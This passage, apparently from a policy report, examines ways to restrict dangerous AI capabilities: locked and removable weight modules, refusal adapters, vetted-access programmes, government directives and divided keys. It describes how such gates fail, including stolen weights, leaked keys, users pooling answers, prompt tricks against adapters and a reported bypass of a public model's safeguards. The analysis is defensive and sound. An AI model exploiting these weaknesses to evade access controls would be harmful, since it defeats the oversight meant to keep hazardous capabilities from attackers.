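The mechanism comes from Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, who apply the security principle of least privilege, which is to give each request only the access it needs. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. Rauba and colleagues rewrite a matrix *W* as a sum of simpler pieces in a fixed order, and a privilege level *g* determines how many of them the model uses:

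*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_*g* *a*_*g*

A lower level uses only some of the pieces that a higher level uses, and raising the level restores the rest. For example, if three pieces contribute 5, 2 and 1 to a result, level 3 uses all three and gives 8, while level 2 uses the first two and gives 7. Removing pieces from an ordinary model ruins its output, so the developer first trains the model to work at both full and reduced levels.

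Vanagas and colleagues adjust each matrix separately. In Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, they give each of 84 matrices ten possible levels, which allows 10^84 combinations. A search program looks for a combination, or profile, that lowers the model's score on one hazardous subject and preserves its other abilities. The provider's servers then apply each user's profile.

Suppose a model has only three dials, each with a maximum of 10.

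| Profile | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology locked | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity locked | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Both locked: the lower setting of each dial | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| The higher setting of each dial | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Any two profiles have a lower and an upper combination like these, which makes the ordered set of profiles a lattice (unrelated to the grids of points, also called lattices, in quantum-resistant signatures). A user under two restrictions gets the lower combination.

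The tests used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues used half the questions to choose the profiles and the other half to check them. This split mattered because the locks looked much stronger on the questions used to choose the profiles.

| Locked subject in Qwen3-1.7B | Drop on search questions | Drop on new questions | Largest possible drop on new questions |
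|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 40.1 points |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | None (a rise of 1.0) | 16.6 points |

These locks are much too weak to protect anything. With biology locked, the model still answered about 61 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 65 per cent when unlocked. A lock with the largest possible effect would have reduced it to guessing, which scores 25 per cent. On a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the biology lock lowered the biology score by 6.1 points, while the chemistry lock raised the chemistry score by 4.1 points.

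The results on combining restrictions may be more useful. If turning a dial down never improved a model's score, adding a second restriction could never weaken the first. Turning some dials down alone did improve the score. In the combinations, however, no lock on Qwen3 lost more than 2.4 points of its effect on the new questions, and none of the losses was statistically significant.

Combining restrictions can reduce a model's usefulness far more than any one of them does alone. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a history question 10 points above the next-best answer, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 6. With either restriction, the margin is 4 and the model still answers correctly. With both, the margin is −2 and it answers incorrectly. If every question behaved this way, the model would get every answer right under either restriction and every answer wrong under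 both. Something similar happened to SmolLM2. No single restriction changed its score on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1.

A provider therefore has to test every combination of restrictions it gives to users, because approving each one separately isn't enough. This brings back some of the work that a single set of weights was supposed to save.

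Vanagas and colleagues claim security only against users who send questions and read answers. They say the dials don't withstand changes to the weights, so the provider's servers must enforce the lock, as they do a service's filters. Someone who steals the weights can run them with every dial at its maximum.

### Users who pool their answers

If one company is allowed to use a model for cybersecurity but not biology, and a partner has the opposite permissions, together they can use it for both by sending each question to whichever company is allowed to ask it. The authoriser may have judged each company safe on the assumption that it lacked access to the other capability.

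Vanagas and colleagues prove in general that users who share answers do at least as well in any subject as the best of them does alone. They therefore require a provider that wants protection against a group to check the upper combination of the group members' profiles, shown in the last row of the small example, and not just each profile separately.

This requirement is hard to meet. If two profiles have no lowered dials in common, their upper combination has every dial at its maximum. In the Qwen3 tests, three of the four upper combinations were identical to the unrestricted model. Two users who share answers may not recover everything that model can do, but the lock doesn't guarantee that they won't. For that guarantee, the provider would have to lower some of the same dials for both users.

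One person with two accounts can also pool answers. An authoriser who reviews applications one at a time would miss this unless somebody checked who was behind each application and which users worked together.

### Adapters that make a model refuse

*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a lock that lets a provider sell a chatbot's features separately. The base model has every feature. For each one that a customer hasn't paid for, the provider attaches an adapter, a set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. An adapter is less than 2 per cent of the model's size and takes about a second to attach when the customer logs in.

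He and colleagues trained adapters for mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. The models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and performance on the other features fell by at most 7 per cent. At most 5 per cent of attempts to trick the models with specially written prompts succeeded, compared with up to 97 per cent for password-locked models.

At first, combining several adapters made a model refuse every request, including permitted ones. He et al. solved this by limiting the combined adapter's strength to that of the strongest single adapter. Some interference remained between overlapping features, such as mathematics and a general-knowledge test that includes mathematical questions. Cybersecurity and ordinary programming overlap at least as much.

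Locket uses adapters to restrict a model that is otherwise unrestricted, so it fails open if an adapter doesn't load. The provider must also keep the weights, because a customer who had them could leave the adapters off. A Tiered Language Model fails closed, since a user without the key gets only the public version.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a different system with the same name, which uses adapters to control access to an organisation's private data. Each adapter has its own key, and the model sends an authorised request to the matching adapter.

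### Knowledge in a removable module

Wybitul suggested building the detector from his 2025 access-control proposal into the model itself. A separate filter is usually smaller than the model it checks and may miss things that the model understands. Wybitul would give the model a small module trained only on, for example, advanced virology. The model would switch the module on whenever it needed that knowledge, which would trigger a check of the user's credentials. He left open whether the method would work in large models.

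Roland and colleagues, at AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a related design with modules that the developer can remove. They added small modules to each layer for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on a virology text always updated the virology modules but updated the shared weights only about half the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ended up in those modules. With them removed, the model performed about as well on virology as one that had never trained on virology texts. One training run could therefore replace the five separate models in the comparison.

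The method also handled incompletely labelled data better than filtering did. When half the training texts had no subject label, the model without its blocks did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. Models trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because the filter had missed unlabelled virology papers.

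The largest model in these tests had 5 billion weights, and the separation improved with size. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this trend continues in the largest commercial models, or whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would undo the separation. They also warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. For example, finding a flaw in hospital software requires much of the same knowledge as fixing it. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) adds that a module can stay perfectly locked and still fail to make the model more useful to the people authorized to open it.

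In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided training from scratch by modifying finished models with roughly 26 billion to 35 billion weights. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. The researchers added eight experts to each layer and trained them on hazardous texts, while training the original experts only on general texts. The developer can then keep the full model for authorised users and delete the new experts from the public version.

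On one model, Qwen3.5, deleting them reduced the score on hazardous biology questions from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, close to what guessing would give, and lowered the score on a general test by 2.9 points. Some of the knowledge had stayed in other parts of the model, so Jin and colleagues had also used an older method to suppress it there. After further training, the full versions, which are meant for authorised users, scored 2 to 6 points lower on hazardous subjects than the original models given the same training.

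That further training raised the public Qwen3.5's score to only 42.8 per cent, while the best rival method's score rose from 44.1 to 78.3. But Jin and colleagues trained their model with the hazardous experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, whereas the rival models had nothing to delete. Even under these favourable conditions, the score on a second model, Intern-S2, rose to 55 per cent. The test shows that a developer can keep improving a model before releasing it, but not how well the public version would resist retraining after release.

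### Small models and leaked keys

The work by Jin and colleagues weakens the objection that removable modules may not work in large models. That objection remains strong for Tiered Language Models, whose largest example is about one-fiftieth the size of Qwen3.5. El Feghali and colleagues expect that larger models might leak in new ways.

The tests also measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about viruses or computer attacks, but a model like Mythos is dangerous because it can work through a long task and find a new software flaw. None of these experiments locked that kind of ability.

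Changing an openly released model often costs only a fraction of what it cost to train, according to *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026). The paper proposes making such changes more expensive, but that would also raise the cost for honest users.

The public file of a Tiered Language Model already contains the locked capability, so anyone with the file needs only the key to unlock it. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 270 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A key that small is easy to send to a hospital but also easy to leak, and the risk of a leak grows with every organisation that receives it, as it does with access to Mythos.

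El Feghali and colleagues leave key management to future work. Splitting the key among several holders, or releasing it only to machines that pass attestation, would have the same limits here as for encrypted weights.

Removable modules are safer in one respect, because the public file doesn't contain them. An outsider would have to obtain the missing experts, which are much larger than a list of swaps. But an authorised user who has the full model can still leak it, and the developer can't recall that copy either.

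A leaked key to an open model works on every downloaded copy, and the developer can't revoke it the way a service can cancel a stolen password or an enforcement point can stop accepting a stolen signing key. The swaps are built into the model from the start of pretraining, so the developer would have to train a new model to change them, and the leaked key would still unlock the old one.

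## Who grants access to restricted models today

Anthropic and OpenAI run their most capable cybersecurity models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so they can cut off a customer's access. During 2026 the two companies wrote most of the rules on who gets access, though from June the US government also had a say.

### From a list of 50 to open applications

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives their number as roughly 50 in early April, while news reports at the time said about 40. On 2 June, after weeks of work with its partners and the US government, the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The government had opposed a smaller expansion in the spring.

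The new members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included power, water and healthcare companies, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic sought organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

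Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 are rated high or critical severity. These figures come from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figures don't show how many of the flaws have been repaired.

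Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such capabilities, far too many to pick by hand. Reviewing 100,000 applications at an hour each would take one person more than 50 years. More approvals also mean more mistakes. If one in a thousand approved applicants were an impostor, a list of 100,000 would include about 100 impostors.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a parallel programme that had given security teams reduced safeguards on its less powerful models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the merged programme, which takes applications from any security team.

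### A hospital applies to Anthropic

Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, though anyone can still use them to review code or fix known flaws. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes those blocks in three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing tools that exploit flaws | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
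| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The hospital group from the earlier example, which wants to look for flaws in its own patient-record system, would probably start with Defense Access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an administrator submits one application for the whole organisation. The administrator gives the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. The application describes the hospital's security work and states that staff log in with more than a password and replace their access keys at least every seven days.

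The hospital's specialists need Red Team Access if they want to attack the system as an intruder would. The hospital must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, and show that it has a real security programme, for example by providing a current certificate. It must show the team's skill through professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Because it operates critical infrastructure, it must also supply its listing in an official registry.

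Anthropic asks applicants for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Wybitul similarly recommended in 2025 relying on facts that are hard to fake.

Other conditions depend on the applicant's word. Red Team applicants must "attest" that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use, but this attestation is a statement by the organisation, not a signed report from a chip. The programme is therefore better at establishing who applicants are than at confirming how carefully their staff will behave.

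When a hospital hires an outside firm to test its systems, as many do, the firm must apply for access to the model and get a second approval before using it for clients. The firm usually provides a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and send the hospital only a finished report that they have reviewed.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight software or the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic and the US government review requests for this tier together, and applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

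Anthropic may refuse even a genuine applicant. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the applicant to share access. Anthropic might therefore refuse an honest security firm whose government could order it to hand over its account. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

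Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days, so the persistent impostor in the earlier example could make 20 attempts in a little over four months. The identity checks should let Anthropic link the attempts, unless the impostor has a supply of false identities.

### What changes after approval

For most organisations, approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on access for a particular group. For Red Team and Specialized Access, only people on the team named in the application may join the group. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its groups lose access until the number is back within the limit.

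From 15 December, organisations with Defense Access may no longer use API keys. These are strings of characters that let a program connect to the model, and a thief could copy them. The approval has no stated end date, but Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The rules forbid some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, extortion and election interference. They also forbid any request with a stated malicious purpose, although a competent attacker would not state one. Safeguards in other subjects stay on, so a hospital with the highest cybersecurity tier gets no extra help with virology. Separate approvals for each subject avoid the problem with nested levels in a Tiered Language Model.

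Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch misuse that vetting misses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of keeping users' data for 30 days, and the programme normally requires that people can review automated alerts. If an approved hospital employee started attacking another organisation, Anthropic would have a record of the requests.

That record could also contain every unpatched weakness in the hospital's software, the same problem that arose in comparing AI gates with key escrow. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control while automated monitoring continues, but this option was not yet generally available when the company last updated its rules. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep their exemption, so monitoring is weakest for a group of customers Anthropic already trusts.

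### Giving users the results instead of the model

Many defenders don't need to prompt a dangerous model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to give them only the model's output. A customer points a product called Claude Security at its own code. Mythos 5 scans the code in the background and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. A person has to approve every repair.

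The hospital's staff never write instructions for the model, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic made this available to all Enterprise plan customers in August, about six weeks before it opened applications for direct access. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products.

The user still learns where the flaws are, which helps attackers as well as defenders, so the method depends on customers scanning only code they own. But it removes the more open-ended risk of someone steering the model towards a new task, and an authoriser needs much less judgement to approve it than to approve a request for full access.

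### OpenAI's two tiers

In April, OpenAI looked much more generous with access than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, with stricter verification unlocking more capable tools, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a few dozen organisations. Approved users in OpenAI's highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

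OpenAI says the programme is now part of its Daybreak product and has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and is open only to organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires approval beyond Red, and customers can reach it only from approved network addresses.

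Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants who they are and what they want to do, and both forbid them from passing the access on. Their lowest tiers differ, and on paper Anthropic's is now less restrictive for individuals. An individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, its most capable cybersecurity model, for defensive tasks with fewer blocks. An individual with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship, only with the standard safeguards, and gets fewer refusals only on older or smaller models.

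OpenAI is stricter about how individuals log in. They must use a physical security key of an approved type, which has to provide signed information about its model when they register it. They can't use a password manager or a phone instead. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, users who no longer have a qualifying key can lose their approval and may have to repeat the identity check.

According to the same guide, a technical fault affected verification for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI corrected it, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but didn't explain the fault. Some people had presumably received access without completing every check, though having to verify again does not prove that any of them were impostors.

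### Vetted access in biology

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, to organisations that pass a review. Researchers who want to build the model into their own software must pass this review, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind*. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biological capabilities that its public models block.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related programme that gives sponsored access to developers of early-detection tools, vaccines and other countermeasures against epidemics and biological weapons. Developers anywhere in the world can apply. OpenAI also gives access to selected US government and allied bodies with an approved public-health or biodefence mission.

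One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Screening adds a later check, because someone who got a dangerous design from an AI model would still have to make it, and a supplier that checks its orders could refuse to help. An attacker with a software exploit needs no supplier, so an authoriser's mistake may be harder to correct in cybersecurity than in biology.

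Smaller biological tools, such as programs that predict a protein's shape, are harder to restrict. University laboratories make many of them and often publish the weights. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has proposed a framework for managed access in which the checks on users would depend on how much harm a tool could do. A laboratory that adopted it would have to run the tool as a service or vet everyone who downloads it. Few laboratories have the staff to do either, and they cannot control a copy once someone has downloaded it.

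Some developers have instead left dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, an open model of DNA, by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. With this approach, nobody has to authorise users, but vaccine researchers can't get the knowledge from the model either. Anyone with the weights can also try to add it back through further training.

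### The government's role since June

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on access to new AI models. It directed federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). It also barred any mandatory federal licence for releasing a model, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

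Ten days later, the government issued Anthropic a mandatory export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the public model it had just released, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality and so couldn't block only the people the order covered.

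Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few simple, known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without bypassing safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported, citing people close to the matter, that agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch days earlier.

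The government had some reason to act quickly. A method that defeated Fable 5's safeguards could have given hundreds of millions of people much of what Glasswing was meant to restrict. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad method, but it said that thousands of hours of testing had not found one, and the public evidence from June shows only a narrow one. Taking both models away from defenders as well as attackers was a severe response to a narrow method. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the order "an own goal" for national defence.

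Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a small list of American companies, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5, according to NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model*. The less restricted model came back before the public one, which makes sense if the government was more worried about unknown users than about capability. By July the administration had restored access to both.

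In the same week as that partial restoration, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, to about 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each one. OpenAI described the procedure more loosely to Roytburg and Nolan, saying that it shared names and officials gave feedback.

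OpenAI complied but objected to making this "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders who needed them. The company also said Sol had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced one that worked.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that general release began on 9 July. The restricted period lasted just under two weeks.

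Later in July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the companies would in future need explicit government approval for their partner lists. A White House official told CNBC that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve AI releases. That week the White House launched Gold Eagle, which Anthropic describes as a coordinated effort to fix software flaws. Gold Eagle helps repair the flaws a model finds but doesn't control who may use the model.

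The administration's August framework was not public, and it left out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Confusion arose in September over the list of trusted partners. An applicant can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen, and a company that believes the government left it off a list by mistake has little to cite in a complaint.

By December, the government's clearest continuing role was helping to review every new applicant to Anthropic's Specialized tier. Anthropic's rules don't mention government review for the two lower tiers. Under OpenAI's rules for Daybreak, OpenAI reviews the requests, and those rules don't mention the government either.

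### Voluntary reviews and unofficial licences

A White House official told Axios in July, about the release of GPT-5.6, that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." This appears to be an accurate account of what the June order requires. The order provided for voluntary reviews, and OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary.

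OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government forced its main rival to take two models offline. OpenAI could reasonably have suspected that refusing would lead to a similar order, whether or not anyone said so. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules since Mythos. Other critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

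Anthropic said in June that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". This would give the government more formal power than the June order does, but also more obligations. A company would know which tests it had to pass, and a court could check whether officials had followed the rules. But the process could be too slow for emergencies, since officials who discover a dangerous bypass can't wait months for a hearing. A law could allow short emergency suspensions and require evidence to extend them.

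The companies face a similar complaint about their own power. Axios called them cybersecurity's "kingmakers" in June, because by choosing their customers they could decide which security firms have the best tools. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets them earn money from a capability they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

Under its October programme, Anthropic now publishes what each tier requires and lets individuals apply, and firms don't have to lobby for a place. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase can't guarantee access to Daybreak. But each company still judges its own decisions. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic sells Claude Security, so it rules on applications from firms whose products may compete with its own.

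### When a comparable open model is available

In June, Anthropic predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos and could release them without safeguards. If one of those companies published its model's weights, an attacker could download them and would have no reason to apply to Anthropic for access.

Something similar has already happened in biology, although the restrictions were at least partly commercial. In May 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and offered it only through a website with restrictions on its use. That November it released the weights to academic researchers who applied for them. In the same month, about six months after the announcement, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy.

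Restricting access to a model like Mythos can give defenders a head start, whose length depends on when they get access. If Anthropic's forecast is right, comparable models will arrive between December 2026 and June 2027.

| Defender's access began | Head start if rivals arrive in December 2026 | If they arrive in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early April, first Glasswing partners | 8 months | 14 months |
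| Early June, second group | 6 months | 12 months |
| Early October, new applicants | 2 months | 8 months |

Expanding access carefully has used up much of the time that restricting it was supposed to provide. This is the best argument for Anthropic's decision in August to offer scans to ordinary business customers before it was ready to give them the model. Partners also need that time for repairs. Anthropic says checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck, so a partner with many flaws to fix and few engineers may still be exposed when an open model arrives.

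Once attackers have an equivalent model, restricting the older one mainly inconveniences defenders. A developer could then relax the rules for that model and keep them for its newest one. OpenAI's tiers already look somewhat like this. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, which only about 20 partners could use in June, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. The restrictions would move to each new generation of models, so no particular skill would stay restricted permanently. This approach is useful only while the newest restricted model is clearly better than the best open one.

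The government's methods have the same limit. Anthropic could obey the June directive because it ran the models itself and could turn them off. The order would not have worked on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. An open model can't be stopped after release, so a framework that excludes open models omits the case where early review matters most. Including them would not help with a foreign developer who had no reason to cooperate, and it would burden researchers who publish harmless models. A rule could exempt harmless models by applying only above a stated level of dangerous capability.

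### Nobody outside holds a key

As far as their published rules show, none of these programmes uses a divided key, threshold signatures, signatures from independent outside keyholders or a public log of approvals. When Anthropic or OpenAI approves a customer, it changes a setting in its own account system, and its servers check that setting when a request arrives.

OpenAI requires physical security keys, which prove that the approved user is the person logging in. The user holds the key, so it can't show that anyone else has agreed to the request.

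The US government comes closest to being a second authoriser, through its role in Specialized Access. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials can veto an application or only comment on it. Nothing it has published suggests that its servers require a key held by officials, so Anthropic could technically admit a customer over their objection. To prevent that, officials would have to rely on the law or on the company's wish to avoid another directive.

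When one company controls access, it can make decisions quickly and correct mistakes easily. Anthropic can aim to answer a Defense applicant in two days and can withdraw access as soon as it sees abuse. Neither would be easy for a committee that had to gather shares of a key. When OpenAI discovered the fault in its verification process, it could remove the affected accounts without asking anyone. But outsiders had no way to find the fault, and OpenAI's notice omits how many accounts were affected and how long they had access.

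## How the designs hold up against insider abuse, coercion and capture

Anthropic and OpenAI each control every part of their own gates, so a dishonest employee, a government order or a change of management could open or close them without any outsider's agreement. The other designs spread control more widely, but each still leaves someone able to defeat the gate. The ratings below assume the technology works as intended.

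| Design | Insider abuse | Coercion | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key divided among several holders | Good if the holders are independent, since one alone can do nothing | Good across several countries, poor if one government can reach enough holders | Partial: whoever appoints the holders eventually controls the key |
| Key escrow, as with Clipper | Partial: misuse needed both agencies | Poor: both agencies answered to one president | Poor: both agencies' leaders could change with the government |
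| Approval committee with a public log | Partial: members may all trust one misleading summary, but outsiders can find misuse later | Partial: publicity makes threats costlier, but a secrecy order can prevent it | Partial: outsiders can see strange approvals but not private influence |
| Keys released only to attested hardware | Good against the operator's staff, poor against whoever edits the approved list | Partial: a government can order the developer to approve different software | Poor if one company controls the list |
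| Chip licences | Partial: one misused signing key can license many chips | Poor with one signer, who can be made to withhold renewals | Partial if several governments must sign, otherwise poor |
| Locks in downloadable weights | Poor: one authorised user can leak the key permanently | Partial: nobody can recall the public file, but a government can demand the key | Partial: new managers cannot alter old copies but can hand out the key |
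| Vetted access run by the developer | Partial: the developer can cut off users, but its own staff may bypass the check | Poor: an order to one company can open or shut the gate | Poor: the company writes the rules and judges its own decisions |

### Holders who fail together

The 0.12 per cent risk of theft calculated earlier for a 3-of-5 scheme assumes that the holders fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of one event that compromises three holders at once, such as a break-in at the company where all three work. The key stays safe only if that event doesn't happen and separate thefts don't reach three holders either, so the risk is

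1 − (0.99 × 0.9988) ≈ 1.1 per cent

This is nearly ten times the original figure. Requiring a fourth signature would help if the event compromised exactly three holders, because the thief would still need one of the other two. The risk would drop to about 0.1 per cent, but the chance of lockout from ordinary absences would rise from 0.12 to 2.3 per cent. If all five holders work for the company, the same break-in may well compromise all of them, in which case the risk stays at about 1 per cent even if every holder has to sign.

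Choosing different holders is better. If no company employs more than two of the five, the thief still needs at least one more holder after the break-in, and the risk is about 0.26 per cent with the threshold still at three. The 1 per cent is invented, and such events are too rare to measure well, but even a probability of one in a thousand would nearly double the original risk.

A shared government matters for the same reason. A government that can order three of the five holders to sign can open the gate, and one that can forbid three of them to sign can lock everyone else out. Holders can also be connected in less obvious ways, as the Bybit signers were when they all relied on a screen that showed false information. If five authorisers each ask the same AI model to summarise an application, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all five.

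Dividing the key also does not stop people who can bypass the quorum, such as an administrator who edits the list of approved programs, a contractor with a working login, or an authorised customer who has a complete copy of the weights. Logs are more useful against these people than against outside thieves, because an employee can be fired and is easier for the police to find.

### Apple's refusal in 2016

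A threat should achieve less against an authoriser who has no means of obeying it. An authoriser who can comply may still refuse, but then has to bear the penalty. Apple was in that position when it refused an American order in 2016, but by 2025 it had made itself unable to read some of its customers' data.

The first dispute followed a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people in December 2015. The FBI seized an attacker's iPhone but could not unlock it, and ten wrong passcodes might have erased its data. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that a court ordered Apple to help on 16 February 2016 after hearing only the government's side.

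The FBI wanted a version of the iPhone's operating system without several of its security features. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called this "something we simply do not have" and refused to create it, arguing that the same technique would work on any number of phones. But Apple could have complied, and Princeton CITP's *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016) pointed out that it could even have used the serial number to restrict the software to the iPhone in question. iPhones accept operating systems that Apple has signed, so the FBI could demand that Apple use its signing key.

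No court decided whether Apple had to obey. On 21 March the government told the judge that an outside party had found a possible way in, and a week later it reported that the FBI had the data. The inspector general found that the head of one FBI unit had only just begun asking vendors for help when the government went to court. One vendor was by then almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. The unit head said that a colleague "was definitely not happy" when the case against Apple could not continue.

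### Britain's order in 2025

Apple later introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups, photos, notes and other files on users' devices. Apple never has these keys, so it cannot read the files even if a court approves a request, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains.

In January 2025 the British government sent Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain the ability to read iCloud accounts. The order reportedly covered Apple's users worldwide, according to the *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy. Computer Weekly reported that the order extended beyond Advanced Data Protection to everything users stored on iCloud.

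Apple had no key to surrender, but it could change its product, and in February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It hadn't built a back door, but according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, it appears to have effectively complied, since Apple would now be able to read British customers' files.

People who had already turned the setting on kept some protection. Apple said it could not turn the setting off for them and would give them time to do so themselves if they wanted to keep using their iCloud accounts. Fifteen other kinds of data, including saved passwords and health records, remained encrypted with keys Apple doesn't have. Apple's inability to comply therefore protected data that was already encrypted, but it did not keep Apple free to offer the setting to new customers.

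In October, the American digital-rights group EFF (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Britain had issued a second demand, limited to British users. Objections from senior American politicians to the first demand may have influenced the change. Apple filed a new legal complaint in 2026, and on 19 November the tribunal that hears such cases confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

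AI developers would find it hard to put themselves in Apple's position. A company that trains a model normally has a readable copy of the weights and can train the model further to remove a restriction. It could destroy that copy and leave only encrypted copies whose keys others hold, but it could then no longer improve or fix the model. A government could also order the company to build the next model without the lock.

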